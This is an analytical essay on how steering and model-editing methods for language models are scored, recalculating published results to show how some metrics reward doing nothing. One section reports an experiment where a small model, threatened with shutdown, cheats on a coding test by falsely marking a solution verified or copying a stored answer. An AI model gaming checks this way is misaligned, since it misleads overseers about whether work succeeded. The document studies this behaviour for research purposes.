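Inference-time intervention, which changes the activations of selected attention heads, worked on both kinds of text. The vectors for myopia and corrigibility (willingness to accept changes to one's own goals) have positive sums, but they made the text they were supposed to promote slightly less likely. Pres and colleagues concluded that earlier work, which relied mostly on multiple-choice questions, may have overstated the success of such interventions. In one of their examples, the corrigibility vector made the model authorise a change to its programming when it chose between two options,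 but not when it answered freely. The test is small and used text that another model wrote, so it is better evidence that one effect can occur without the other than of how often this happens.

Averages over many questions can hide even more. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested CAA on the same model with 36 datasets, each about a different behaviour. They built vectors from seven types of prompt, with 250 training and 500 test samples for each combination. For every test question, they subtracted the unsteered logit difference from the steered one. They steered in only one direction, so this is a shift from the baseline, not a bidirectional delta.

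All seven prompt types had a positive average effect, but the logit difference moved the wrong way on about a third of the samples. That share ranged from 29 to 43 per cent across prompt types and from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets. Tan and colleagues had found the same problem with slopes, which went in the wrong direction for almost half the questions in several of their 40 datasets.

The average shift can be positive despite these figures because the shifts vary in size. If two thirds of questions gain 2 log-odds and one third lose 1, the mean gain is 1. The share of samples that moved the wrong way can also mislead. It includes shifts far too small to change a decision, so a third of samples moving the wrong way doesn't mean that steering broke a third of the answers. It also favours doing nothing, because a no-op has a wrong-way share of zero, which is better than the result on any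 of the 36 datasets. A very weak push in an irrelevant direction could score about 50 per cent while being just as useless.

### Emotion and authorization directions

A 2026 post, *Emotion steering moves cheat*, reports movement in both directions and estimates the smallest effect it could detect. The author gave Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, a coding test it had already failed seven times and threatened to shut it down if it failed again. The model could keep trying honestly or use a forbidden shortcut, such as setting a variable that falsely marks the solution as verified. Another language model judged whether each response cheated.

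One steering vector pointed toward calm and confidence. The other came from stories about AI agents that acted with or without authorization. The table gives cheating rates for six of the results in per cent and differences in percentage points.

| Vector and shortcut | Subtracted | Unsteered | Added | Delta | Rise when added | Fall when subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, false "verified" variable | 4 | 26 | 44 | +40 | +18 | +22 |
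| Emotion, copying a stored answer | 0 | 46 | 8 | +8 | −38 | +46 |
| Authorization, false report to a website, task described as authorized | 20 | 65 | 72 | +52 | +7 | +45 |
| The same, described as unauthorized | 31 | 42 | 69 | +38 | +27 | +11 |
| Authorization (later set of stories), false "verified" variable | 34 | 76 | 66 | +32 | −10 | +42 |
| Authorization, copying a stored answer, permission ambiguous | 12 | 4 | 7 | −5 | +3 | −8 |

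The post describes the authorization vector as working both ways because the delta was clearly positive in seven of the ten results it lists. Looking at each direction separately weakens that description. The largest delta, 52 points, combines a 45-point fall and a 7-point rise. In the fifth row, steering in either direction reduced cheating. The emotion vector also reduced cheating in both directions when the shortcut was a stored answer. Those reductions were 38 and 46 points, but the delta was only 8 because it measures the difference between them.

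The author estimates that with 30 to 50 responses per setting, the difference between two settings has a margin of error of about 20 to 25 points, so a single effect below about 20 points would be undetectable. Most of the authorization tests used 100 responses, which reduces the margin to about 14 points. A second judge often disagreed about what counted as cheating, and the author trusts only gaps of more than about 15 points to hold up under a different judge.

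None of the ten authorization results exceeds 15 points in both directions. Six move the intended way in both, which is some evidence of two-way control, but each result alone is much weaker evidence than its delta suggests. The emotion vector's 40-point delta on the first shortcut is well outside the noise, but its 18-point rise, from 50 responses per setting, has a 95 per cent interval from roughly zero to 36.

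This is also weak evidence because it comes from one small model, only one judge scored the authorization tests, and the forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written or edited with language models. The arithmetic about deltas doesn't depend on these weaknesses.

### What fixes and breaks add

When the target behaviour is answering correctly, the delta has a simple relation to the before-and-after table. Let G₊ be the net gain with the vector added and G₋ the net gain with it subtracted. On N questions,

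delta in accuracy = (G₊ − G₋)/N

A large delta can therefore come entirely from damage done by the reversed vector. In the running example, the model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. Suppose vector X changes nothing when added but breaks 450 right answers when subtracted, which gives it a delta of 45 points. Vector Y fixes 40 errors without breaking anything when added and changes nothing when subtracted, so its delta is 4 points. X scores far higher, although only Y can improve the model. A vector like X could even reach a delta of 90 points if subtracting it broke all 900 right answers.

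Net gain has the opposite weakness because it can rank a no-op above an intervention with strong effects. Neither net gain nor informedness measures changes in confidence.

Flip counts still need to be checked against the correct answers. In one example from Esakkiraja and colleagues, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. The unsteered model correctly explains that it can't play music. When steered toward tool calls, it sets the volume to 100. This counts as a success in their flip rate because the decision changed, but in a table of right and wrong answers it is a break, since a correct response became a wrong one.

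Some behaviours have no correct answer, so fixes and breaks don't apply. Researchers studying how a model represents a behaviour may care more about the model's confidence than its decisions. In both cases, the delta is a reasonable main result, provided the report also gives the unsteered score and the number of flips each way.

Neither kind of score covers behaviours outside the test. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) examined a steering vector that reduced sycophantic agreement in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had passed a test of its intended effect. The vector also made the model agree less with factually correct statements. Researchers can't reliably predict such side effects from how closely two steering vectors align. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that the usual measure of alignment explained at most 19 per cent of the variation in how steering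 one behaviour affected another. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

Off-target effects also need separate figures for each direction. When Yang and colleagues reversed vectors that had slightly improved Gemma-2-2B's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, some of the gains disappeared and others became losses. Subtracting one steered score from the other would have mixed those changes. In Raj's writing tests, some responses did not finish even at double the length limit, so he removed 12 of the 288 sets of three responses before the judge scored them. All 12 came from Llama 3.1, seven with the refusal vector subtracted and five with the hallucination vector added, so the averages for those behaviours leave out some of the worst damage.

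## Two purpose-built steering scores, recalculated

Clark, an independent researcher, built two scores meant to reward steering that changes the intended answers and leaves the rest alone. One, Steering F1, comes from the *AntiPaSTO* paper. He used the other, Surgical Informedness, in a forum comment comparing 15 steering methods. Both give zero to a method that does nothing, and he published enough raw figures with each to recalculate the results.

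### How Steering F1 works

AntiPaSTO makes a small, reversible change to a model's weights. Clark trains it on 800 pairs of prompts that are identical except that the model is described as honest in one and dishonest in the other. He then applies it with a multiplier of 1 or −1. The test dilemmas have yes-or-no answers, and a flip is a change in which answer the model is more likely to give.

A post accompanying the paper explains that Clark first optimised changes in log-probability, but the model often just became more emphatic about the answer it already gave. He therefore switched to counting flips, or changed decisions, then added penalties for flips in the wrong direction and on unrelated questions. Without those penalties, a random disturbance would get a positive score.

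The score starts from three counts: target answers that flip as intended (correct), target answers that flip the opposite way (wrong), and control answers that flip in either direction (off-target).

net correct = max(0, correct − wrong)

precision = net correct / (net correct + off-target flips)

recall = net correct / number of target questions

Steering F1 = 100 × [2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)] × mass factor

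The mass factor depends on the probabilities the model gives its answers and is usually close to 1. Clark also weights each flip by how confident the unsteered model was.

The formula is easier to follow in a shorter form. Writing n for net correct, a for off-target flips and N for the number of target questions, the part in square brackets simplifies to

2n / (n + a + N)

A no-op has n = 0 and scores zero. A near no-op scores close to zero because the denominator is N however few answers change. For example, an intervention that fixes two answers out of a thousand scores close to zero even if its precision is perfect.

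For the running example, these scores count fixes as correct flips and breaks as wrong flips, with no control flips, no confidence weights and a mass factor of 1.

| Intervention | 900 right, 100 wrong at baseline | 500 right, 500 wrong at baseline |
|---|---|---|
| A (changes nothing) | 0 | 0 |
| B (2% fix rate, no breaks) | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| C (40% fix rate, 5% break rate) | 0 | 29.8 |

On the balanced set, C scores far higher than B. On the original set, C ties with the no-op, because "correct minus wrong" is the same quantity as net gain, and C's net gain there is −5. Steering F1 is therefore as sensitive to class imbalance as net gain is. Testing both directions can reduce this sensitivity, because steering away from honesty can flip, as intended, the already honest answers that steering toward honesty can only spoil.

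### The same zero for inaction and damage

The max(0, …) in the formula sets every negative net count to zero. Clark intends this as a strict rule that gives no credit to a method that does more harm than good, but it also gives such a method the same score as one that does nothing.

His full results, covering several model families, contain 13 scores of 0.0. In five of these almost nothing changed. In the other eight, between 9.5 and 30.1 per cent of control answers flipped, and in seven of those more target answers moved the wrong way than the right way. Two examples show the range:

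| Model and method | Flipped as intended | Flipped the wrong way | Control answers flipped | Steering F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, standard steering vector | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, honest/dishonest prompt | 2.8% | 18.8% | 17.4% | 0.0 |

The accompanying post correctly gives zero as the score for no intervention. It also says that random flipping would score below zero, but the formula in the paper can't produce a negative score. Random flipping would score slightly above zero on average, because clipping raises negative results to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

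The size of this effect depends on the number of target questions. The published flip rates rise in steps of about a quarter of a percentage point, which suggests that about 395 of the 1,360 dilemmas counted as honesty questions. If an intervention flips 30 per cent of those at random, half in each direction, along with 30 per cent of the controls, the difference between correct and wrong flips has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 11. After clipping, the mean is about 4.3, which gives an average score of about 1.7, tiny but still higher than a no-op's score.

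Removing the clip would fix both problems. The short formula works for negative n. With the confidence-weighted rates, it gives the Qwen3-0.6B prompt a score of about −16 before the mass factor is applied. The inert vector would still score zero.

### Whether 40 control questions can matter

AntiPaSTO's main result, on Gemma-3-1B, depends heavily on whether the score counts flips or compares rates. The weighted net correct rate for this result is 26.9 − 1.6 = 25.3 per cent. The table shows the score, before the mass factor, for different shares of flipped controls.

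| How flips enter the formula | No controls flipped | 47% flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw counts, 1,360 targets and 40 controls | 40.4 | 39.9 | 39.5 |
| Raw counts, 395 targets and 40 controls | 40.4 | 38.9 | 37.4 |
| Rates, each group counted as 100% | 40.4 | 29.4 | 22.5 |

With raw counts, changing every control answer would cost at most three points. With rates it costs nearly 18.

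The paper's published scores fit a calculation from rates, although its wording suggests counts. The best run on Gemma-3-12B had a weighted net correct rate of 46.9 per cent, flipped 67.9 per cent of controls and had a mass value of 1.00. Using rates gives a score of 43.7, close to the published 43.9, while raw counts would give more than 60. For the prompt on Qwen3-4B, using rates gives 2.5, and the published score is 2.6. The controls therefore affect the published scores.

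The published off-target rates may also cover more than 40 questions. A single run on 40 questions can only produce multiples of 2.5 per cent, and an average of three runs only multiples of about 0.83 per cent. The published rates include 0.3, 1.6 and 9.5 per cent, which fit neither, so they either average many more runs or include additional questions.

Some rows cannot be reproduced. AntiPaSTO's published score on Qwen3-14B is 25.7, but the highest score possible with the weighted rates listed beside it is 20.3, even with no off-target flips. Prompting on the same model scores 0.0 in one table and 8.3 in another, while the score calculated from its rates is about 0.5.

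### An off-target rate of 2.1 or 47.0 per cent

For AntiPaSTO on Gemma-3-1B, the off-target rate is 2.1 per cent in the accompanying post but 47.0 per cent in the paper's main table and full results. The post and the paper have the same figures for intended flips (29.9 per cent), wrong flips (1.9 per cent) and the score (31.2). The off-target rate for prompting also differs, at 8.2 per cent in the post and 13.4 per cent in the paper, but its score is the same in both.

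We can't tell from the formula which off-target rate belongs with the published score of 31.2. Calculated from rates and the mass factor, the score is about 27 with 47.0 and about 37 with 2.1. The published score is an average over training runs with a standard deviation of 5.3, so it is roughly one standard deviation from each calculated score. An off-target rate of about 24 per cent would reproduce it. One of the two figures could be weighted by confidence and the other not, but neither source labels them that way.

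Steering changed nearly a third of the honesty answers. If it changed only 2.1 per cent of the control answers, it affected almost nothing else, as the post says. But if the figure is 47.0 per cent, steering changed a larger share of the control answers than of the honesty answers.

Other results in the paper favour the less flattering reading. Clark reports average log-odds for a run on OLMo-3-7B-Think, chosen as a clean example. Going from a multiplier of −1 to 1 raised the honesty score by 0.8, but it raised the scores on both kinds of control by more, with increases of 1.0 on mathematics questions and 1.6 on arbitrary preferences. Some controls may be easy to move because neither answer is better, as when a model is asked whether its favourite colour is blue or red. The results therefore don't prove that the method acts indiscriminately, but they make "surgical" hard to defend as a description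 of that run.

Steering F1 penalizes this kind of breadth only lightly. An intervention that flipped every target as intended but also flipped every control would score 67. A stricter score would subtract the off-target rate from the net correct rate, much as informedness subtracts break rate from fix rate. With unweighted rates on Gemma-3-1B, AntiPaSTO gets 28.0 − 47.0 = −19.0 and the prompt gets 8.7 − 13.4 = −4.7, so the inert vector ranks first with zero. On the smaller Gemma-3-270M, AntiPaSTO gets +18.4, the only positive result in the full table.

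I'd be wary of adopting either ranking alone.

Subtracting the control rate from the target rate penalises vectors that also change the controls, but it ranks an inert vector first. Steering F1 ranks the inert vector last, but it barely penalises a method that flips nearly half the controls. Reporting the target and control rates side by side avoids having to choose between the two scores.

### Confidence weighting and the margin over prompting

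Clark weights each flip by the unsteered model's log-odds for its answer, divided by the spread of the log-odds within that group of questions. This division allows comparison between models with different levels of confidence. Within a group, flipping an answer with log-odds of 3 counts 30 times as much as flipping one with log-odds of 0.1.

This puts near no-ops at a disadvantage, because weak steering mostly flips answers that were almost evenly balanced. It also explains most of the gap in the paper's headline comparison, where AntiPaSTO scores 6.9 times as high as prompting on Gemma-3-1B.

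| | AntiPaSTO | Prompting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published Steering F1 | 31.2 | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| Recalculated, weighted flips | 27.0 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| Recalculated, unweighted flips | 29.5 | 14.3 | 2.1 |

Prompting flipped 10.0 per cent of target answers as intended, but the weighted figure is only 2.9, so most of those answers were close calls to begin with. Weighting lowers AntiPaSTO's figure only slightly, from 29.9 to 26.9. The weighted scores therefore reflect a real difference in how close the changed answers were before steering. But the unweighted flip rates are the better measure of how many decisions each method changed as intended, and AntiPaSTO's rate is three times that of prompting.

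Weighting can also turn a net loss into a net gain. On Gemma-3-4B, the prompt flipped 20.8 per cent of target answers the right way and 23.9 per cent the wrong way. Weighting changed these figures to 22.5 and 22.0 per cent, and the prompt scored 0.6 instead of zero.

### What the probability-mass factor measures

The paper describes the mass factor as a penalty for weak shifts. It defines the mass at a given multiplier as the total change in the answer probabilities from the unsteered model. It then takes the smaller of the values for the two steering directions, divides it by a reference value and squares the result. A method that changes nothing should therefore have a mass of zero.

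In the results, the standard steering vector on Gemma-3-1B flips no answers and has a mass of 0.99. AntiPaSTO flips nearly a third of the targets and has a mass of 0.95. If a higher mass meant a stronger effect, the standard vector would have a stronger effect than AntiPaSTO despite flipping nothing. Under the definition, the unsteered model also couldn't serve as the reference, because it differs from itself by zero.

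The results suggest that the mass is the total probability the model gives to the two permitted answers, "Yes" and "No". An unsteered model that follows the instructions gives them nearly all its probability, but heavy steering may shift some to other words. The results for Gemma-3-270M support this interpretation. AntiPaSTO's mass on that model is 0.90 and the nearly inert vector's is 0.89, so the unsteered mass is probably about the same. Dividing by the unsteered mass gives a factor close to 1, which the published score of 38.7 requires. Squaring 0.90 without that division would cap the score at about 34.

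On this reading, the factor sensibly penalises incoherent output, since a preference for "Yes" over "No" means little if the model was about to write something else. But the factor is then highest for interventions that disturb the model least, the opposite of what the paper's description implies. A no-op gains nothing from this because the rest of its score is zero, but a weak intervention gains relative to a stronger one.

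### Surgical Informedness

That is what happened in the forum comment on *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, a post about contrastive weight steering. The researchers train one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, subtract the second copy's weights from the first's, and add the difference to the model they want to steer. They found that this often generalised further than activation steering, but acknowledge that they tested side effects only with narrow multiple-choice questions.

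The comment compares a version of weight steering with an engineered prompt and 13 methods that act on activations. Each method is meant to make the model give less weight to Authority, a category of moral judgement about respect for rules and superiors. The off-target category is Care, which concerns harm to others. The main column reports Surgical Informedness, and other columns give separate forward and reverse scores and a squared mass value.

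The comment gives no formula, but the columns fit a simple one:

Surgical Informedness = (forward score + reverse score)/2 × squared mass × 100

| Method | Forward | Reverse | Squared mass × 100 | Calculated | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directional ablation | 0.32 | +1.00 | 80.1 | 52.9 | 52.90 |
| linear_act | −0.19 | +1.00 | 49.9 | 20.2 | 20.24 |
| Weight steering | 0.02 | +0.37 | 99.9 | 19.5 | 19.03 |
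| Engineered prompt | 0.50 | −0.02 | 71.7 | 17.2 | 17.36 |
| spherical | 0.16 | n/a | 30.3 | 4.8 | 4.98 |
| chars | −0.26 | 0.00 | 68.3 | −8.9 | −9.16 |

The formula matches all 15 rows to within rounding. The method labelled "spherical" has no reverse score, and the formula works for it with the forward score alone. The name and the range from −1 to 1 suggest that each directional score is the informedness of the flips, but this is also an inference.

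Weight steering scores 19.03 and the engineered prompt 17.36. The comment's summary, part of a caption labeled AI-generated, describes this as a win for weight steering. But the prompt has the higher average of forward and reverse scores, 0.24 against 0.19. Weight steering ranks first only because the mass factor is squared. Without the squaring, the prompt would score about 20.5 and weight steering about 19.0. The prompt would stay ahead with any exponent on the mass factor below about 1.4.

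Weight steering looks worse on the forward scores. If "forward" means making the model give Authority less weight, which was the purpose of the comparison, weight steering's score of 0.02 is barely distinguishable from no effect on decisions. Almost all of the 19.03 score comes from the reverse direction, although the caption cites it as evidence that verdicts flip in the right direction. Weight steering did lower the model's log-odds on Authority by 0.89 on average, but it didn't change many verdicts on balance. The prompt lowered the log-odds by 2.98 and had a forward score of 0.50.

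Unlike Steering F1, this score can go below zero, so it distinguishes a harmful method from one that does nothing. Multiplying by the mass factor is also a problem for negative scores, because a lower mass brings them closer to zero. If "chars" had produced less coherent output with the same directional scores, its result would have improved.

### Reverse scores of exactly 1

Five of the 15 methods have a reverse score of exactly +1.00, which requires flipping every answer the method was supposed to flip and no others. It would be surprising for a third of the methods to manage this on a large set, especially since their forward scores range from −0.19 to 0.34, but not if only one or two answers were available to flip.

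The missing score for "spherical" also suggests a very small class, since a rate is undefined when its denominator is zero. But if every method had started from the same unsteered answers, the class would have been empty for all of them or none. The calculation may have dropped questions on which the steered model gave no usable answer. This is consistent with "spherical" having the second-lowest mass in the table.

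The test set may have been small enough for this to happen. The questions probably come from *tiny-mfv*, a collection that Clark, under the user name wassname, built from 132 survey vignettes about moral violations. Split across the seven moral categories mentioned in the comment, that would be about 19 vignettes per category on average. Each vignette appears in several wordings, but those are not independent tests. If the unsteered model condemned nearly every violation of authority, only a handful of answers could flip toward condemnation.

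Two flips out of two would be weak evidence, because the true flip rate could still be as low as 22 per cent by the method used earlier for zero breaks. With one flip out of one, it could be as low as 5 per cent.

A tiny class would also let an intervention that does almost nothing rank near the top of the table. If only one answer could be flipped in the reverse direction, an intervention that flipped it and changed nothing else would have a forward score of 0, a reverse score of 1 and a mass close to 100. Its overall score would be about 50, second only to directional ablation's 52.90. The method labelled "linear_act" already shows part of the problem. It did worse than no intervention in the forward direction, where its score is negative, but it ranks above both weight steering and the prompt because its reverse score is +1.00.

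Leaving out the reverse scores and multiplying the forward score by squared mass changes the ranking. The prompt scores 35.9 and rises from tenth to fifth, weight steering scores 2.0 and falls from ninth to eleventh, and directional ablation falls from first to sixth. This version can't show whether a method works in both directions, so it is only a check on the published ranking.

### Spread and side effects in proportion to the effect

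The comment's other table gives the average change in log-odds for Authority and Care, each with a standard deviation. It marks the lowest standard deviation and the smallest change in Care as the best results. A no-op would have the best result in both columns, with zero in each.

The same bias helps any weak method. Weight steering has the third smallest average effect of the 14 methods in that table. It also has the lowest standard deviation on Authority, 0.58, which the caption describes as lower uncertainty. Dividing both the standard deviation and the change in Care by the change in Authority gives a fairer comparison.

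| Method | Change in Authority | Standard deviation | SD / effect | Change in Care | Care / effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered prompt | −2.98 | 1.20 | 0.40 | −1.64 | 0.55 |
| sspace_ablate | −2.89 | 0.86 | 0.30 | −2.79 | 0.97 |
| cosine_gated | −2.08 | 0.64 | 0.31 | −1.88 | 0.90 |
| mean_diff | −1.93 | 1.11 | 0.58 | −1.72 | 0.89 |
| Weight steering | −0.89 | 0.58 | 0.65 | −0.49 | 0.55 |
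| chars | −0.45 | 0.61 | 1.36 | −0.40 | 0.89 |

Weight steering has the lowest standard deviation of the 14 methods, but it ranks tenth when standard deviation is measured relative to average effect. "Chars", which has the second-lowest standard deviation, ranks last on this measure because its standard deviation is larger than its average effect.

Weight steering does better on Care. "Chars" has the smallest raw change, but it moves Care by 0.89 points for every point it moves Authority. Weight steering and the engineered prompt move Care by only 0.55, well below the 0.84 to 0.97 of all the other methods. So weight steering seems more selective than the activation methods here, and its high rank in the raw column is justified. The prompt ranks eighth in that column, although it is just as selective as weight steering and has more than three times the effect.

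If all of the prompt's changes shrank in proportion until its average effect on Authority was −0.89, the standard deviation would be 0.36 and the change in Care would be −0.49. The prompt would then match weight steering on side effects and have a smaller spread, only because its effects were weaker.

Ratios ignore the size of an effect. A push that moved Authority by 0.01 and Care by 0.001 would have an excellent ratio but no practical value, and the ratio is undefined for a no-op. When effects are small, noise in the denominator can also make the ratio swing widely. A report should therefore give the size of the effect alongside the ratio.

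According to the comment, weight steering also ran at a different strength from the one intended, and its effect should grow after recalibration. Its small effect, high mass and low spread may therefore be due more to a low strength setting than to the method itself. The comment also describes the replication as a quick one on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, while the activation results come from an earlier run on Qwen3.5-4B. If weight steering ran on the smaller model, the rows don't share a baseline, and the gap between 19.03 and 17.36 is too small to rank the methods.

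## Combining success and preservation in one score

Clark's two scores are based on changed decisions, so an unchanged model gets zero. Many other benchmarks rate how well an intervention achieved its purpose and how well it preserved everything else, then average the ratings. Preservation means staying close to the unchanged model, so the unchanged model itself gets full marks for it. If a judge rates the quality of its answers directly, it gets nearly full marks. Whether those marks raise its combined score depends on the kind of average.

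### Arithmetic and harmonic means

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that several later steering papers have reused. The task is to make a model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three things: whether the concept is there, whether the answer addresses the instruction, and whether the text is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three,

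3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

and it is zero if any rating is zero. An unsteered model that answers well and never mentions the concept gets 0, 2 and 2.

| Answer | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Concept clear, answer weaker | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Middling on everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
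| Fluent, but only about the concept | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |

With an arithmetic mean, doing nothing ties with steering that puts the concept in clearly and weakens the answer, and it beats steering that is middling on everything. Preservation supplies two of the three ratings, which sets a high bar. If each rating runs from 0 to 1, with s for success and q for average preservation, steering beats a no-op only when

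s > 2(1 − q)

To outscore doing nothing, a method that loses 30 per cent of preservation would need a success rating above 60 per cent. With a harmonic mean, it would need only success and preservation scores above zero.

The harmonic mean also changes which steering strength researchers choose. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, picked the best on half of the ten instructions and scored it on the other half. Stronger steering always lowered the instruction rating, so if a vector hardly ever produced the concept, an arithmetic mean would favour the weakest setting, much as net gain favoured no steering on the clinical records. The harmonic mean gives no credit for weakening the steering when the concept is absent.

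But the combined score is zero both for an untouched answer and for a fluent essay on the Golden Gate Bridge that ignores the question, and most users would much prefer the untouched answer. This is acceptable for comparing how well methods insert a concept, which is what Wu and colleagues wanted to know, but it makes the score a poor guide to whether anyone should use the steering.

### When unsteered answers already contain the concept

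A no-op scores zero only if the concept never appears without steering. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatically written labels for features in the Gemma 2 models. Some of these labels are broad, and an ordinary answer about code could easily match one such as "terms related to programming errors and error handling".

How much this helps a no-op depends on whether the harmonic mean is taken before or after averaging over answers. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) takes the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings and then averages over answers. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) averages each rating over five test answers and then takes the harmonic mean of those averages. The table gives a no-op's score under both rules, assuming that the concept rating is 2 for answers where the concept appears and 0 for the rest, and that the other ratings are always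 2.

| Unsteered answers with the concept | Harmonic mean first | Averages first |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.50 |

With five test answers, the concept only has to appear by chance in one of them to produce the 0.86. Averaging the ratings before taking the harmonic mean can also reward a method that never produces a good answer. Suppose half of its answers are unchanged (0, 2, 2) and the other half ignore the question and talk about the concept (2, 0, 2). The average ratings are 1, 1 and 2, and their harmonic mean is 1.2, even though each answer scores zero on its own.

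The main results table in *AxBench* doesn't include the unsteered model. The average scores it lists range from 0.894 for a written prompt to 0.026 for a learned vector called SSV, with the averaged-difference vector at 0.239. Yang and colleagues use the same score, and on Gemma-2-2B one of their methods lowered it by an average of 0.017 relative to the unsteered model. Scores can't be negative, so the unsteered model must have averaged at least 0.017. In *AxBench*, SSV scored 0.001 on the same model and layer. The two studies used different numbers of concepts, but SSV probably did worse there than no steering.

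The win rates in *AxBench* penalize inaction less than its scores do. Wu and colleagues compared each method, concept by concept, with vectors from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that breaks activations down into many separate features. They counted a tie as half a win. In the case just mentioned, SSV had a win rate of 32.0 per cent even though its score was only 0.001.

Almost all of the SAE vectors' win rate must come from ties at zero. An answer without a zero rating scores at least 1, so one such answer among five gives a concept an average of at least 0.2. With an overall average of 0.001 across 500 concepts, at most three concepts can have such an answer. The SAE vectors must therefore have tied at zero on about 64 per cent of concepts, with each tie counted as half a win, and a method that always scored zero would also have had a win rate of about 32 per cent.

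Yang and colleagues account for the baseline by subtracting the unsteered model's score. *Steerable by Design* (2026) instead reports separate scores for steering and preservation. The steering score is the concept rating, and the preservation score is the harmonic mean of the other two ratings, calculated for each answer. Readers can therefore see that an unchanged model gets nearly full marks for preservation and almost none for steering.

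Reporting the unsteered model's scores also helps, because it shows how much credit a combined score gives for doing nothing. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) does this for a test of formatting instructions. With no steering and no instruction in the prompt, Phi-3-mini scores 11.9 and 92.4, presumably for following the format and for response quality. The arithmetic mean of the two is 52 and the harmonic mean is 21, so the unsteered model gets about a fifth of the maximum score even under the stricter average.

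### Unedited models in editing benchmarks

Besides efficacy and specificity (also called locality), model-editing studies usually report a third score, generalisation, which is success on rewordings of the edited question.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the CounterFact benchmark and included the unedited GPT-2 XL in its results. The unedited model scored roughly 22 out of 100 for efficacy, 25 for generalisation and 78 for specificity. The harmonic mean of these scores is about 30, compared with an arithmetic mean of about 42.

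CounterFact edits introduce false facts, and an edit succeeds if the model finds the false answer more probable than the true one. Unedited GPT-2 XL already did so for about a fifth of the facts, so its efficacy isn't zero. Specificity requires the model to find the true answer to a neighbouring question more probable than the false one, and the unedited model failed this test on about a fifth of those questions.

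The baseline for the combined score is therefore 30, the unedited model's score. An editor that succeeded on every edit and every rewording would still score lower if its specificity fell below about 13.

If specificity were measured as agreement with the unedited model, unedited GPT-2 XL would score 100 on it instead of 78. Its arithmetic mean would rise from 42 to 49, but its harmonic mean would rise only from about 30 to 31, because the harmonic mean depends mostly on the two low scores.

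Pooling the questions is worse than using either average. Suppose each edit comes with one direct question, two rewordings of it and ten unrelated questions. Suppose also that specificity means agreement with the old model, and that the old model gives none of the new answers.

| | No-op | Editor that makes every edit but changes 4 of 10 unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 questions pooled | 76.9% | 69.2% |
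| Arithmetic mean of the three scores | 33.3 | 86.7 |
| Harmonic mean of the three scores | 0 | 81.8 |

The no-op gets the highest pooled score because ten of the 13 questions reward leaving the model unchanged. If each edit had 100 unrelated questions instead of ten, a no-op would score 97.1 per cent. An editor that made every edit but changed four of the 100 unrelated answers would score 96.1 per cent.

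In the more recent study by Gu, Huang and colleagues, the unedited model had higher specificity than two of the three editors, but the harmonic mean of its efficacy and specificity was 38.5. All three editors score higher on this combined measure, since even the lowest efficacy and lowest specificity among them have a harmonic mean of 47.6.

### Ratios and Pareto fronts

Some researchers divide the benefit by the side effects instead of averaging. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) steers models on harmfulness, hallucination or bias and measures the effect on behaviours it did not target. Its "entanglement" score is the root mean square of the changes on the untargeted datasets. Only a no-op would score zero, because improvements count as changes too.

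Siu and colleagues then divide effectiveness by entanglement. For a no-op, this gives 0/0, but a near no-op can get a very high ratio if its side effects are even smaller than its tiny benefit. A method called LAT has ratios of 7.05 and 8.70 for reducing bias in two of the three models, although Siu and colleagues note that its absolute effect was low. The best method for harmfulness has ratios in the same range, from 5.96 to 9.40, though its effects were much larger.

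Nine of the 44 published ratios are negative. Entanglement can't be negative, so a negative ratio means that the target behaviour got worse, and leaving the model alone would have been better in all nine cases. Siu and colleagues instead read these as cases where side effects grew more than the target behaviour improved.

Plotting effect against side effects avoids having to combine them into an average or a ratio. One method dominates another if it does better on one axis and at least as well on the other, and the Pareto front consists of the methods that no other method dominates. When side effects can't fall below zero, a no-op is on the front unless some intervention has an effect with no side effects, so being on the front doesn't show that a method does anything.

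When side effects are signed, so that improvements count as negative, an intervention with a real effect and a negative side-effect total would in principle beat the unsteered model on both success and preservation. Weak steering sometimes improved scores on unrelated tests in the study by Yang and colleagues.

Their results for English prompts on Gemma-2-2B show how easily a method with little or no effect can rank first. All figures are changes from the unsteered model on the 0-to-2 scales. A-PSR, a steering method from *Steer Like the LLM*, learns to imitate the effect of a prompt, and AUSteer adjusts selected components of the model.

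| Method | Gain in concept | Loss in instruction | Loss in fluency | Gain in harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 | 0.947 |
| Written prompt | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 | 0.844 |
| Averaged-difference vector | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 | 0.219 |
| Random direction | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.004 | −0.006 |
| No-op | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AUSteer | −0.008 | 0.003 | 0.022 | −0.011 |

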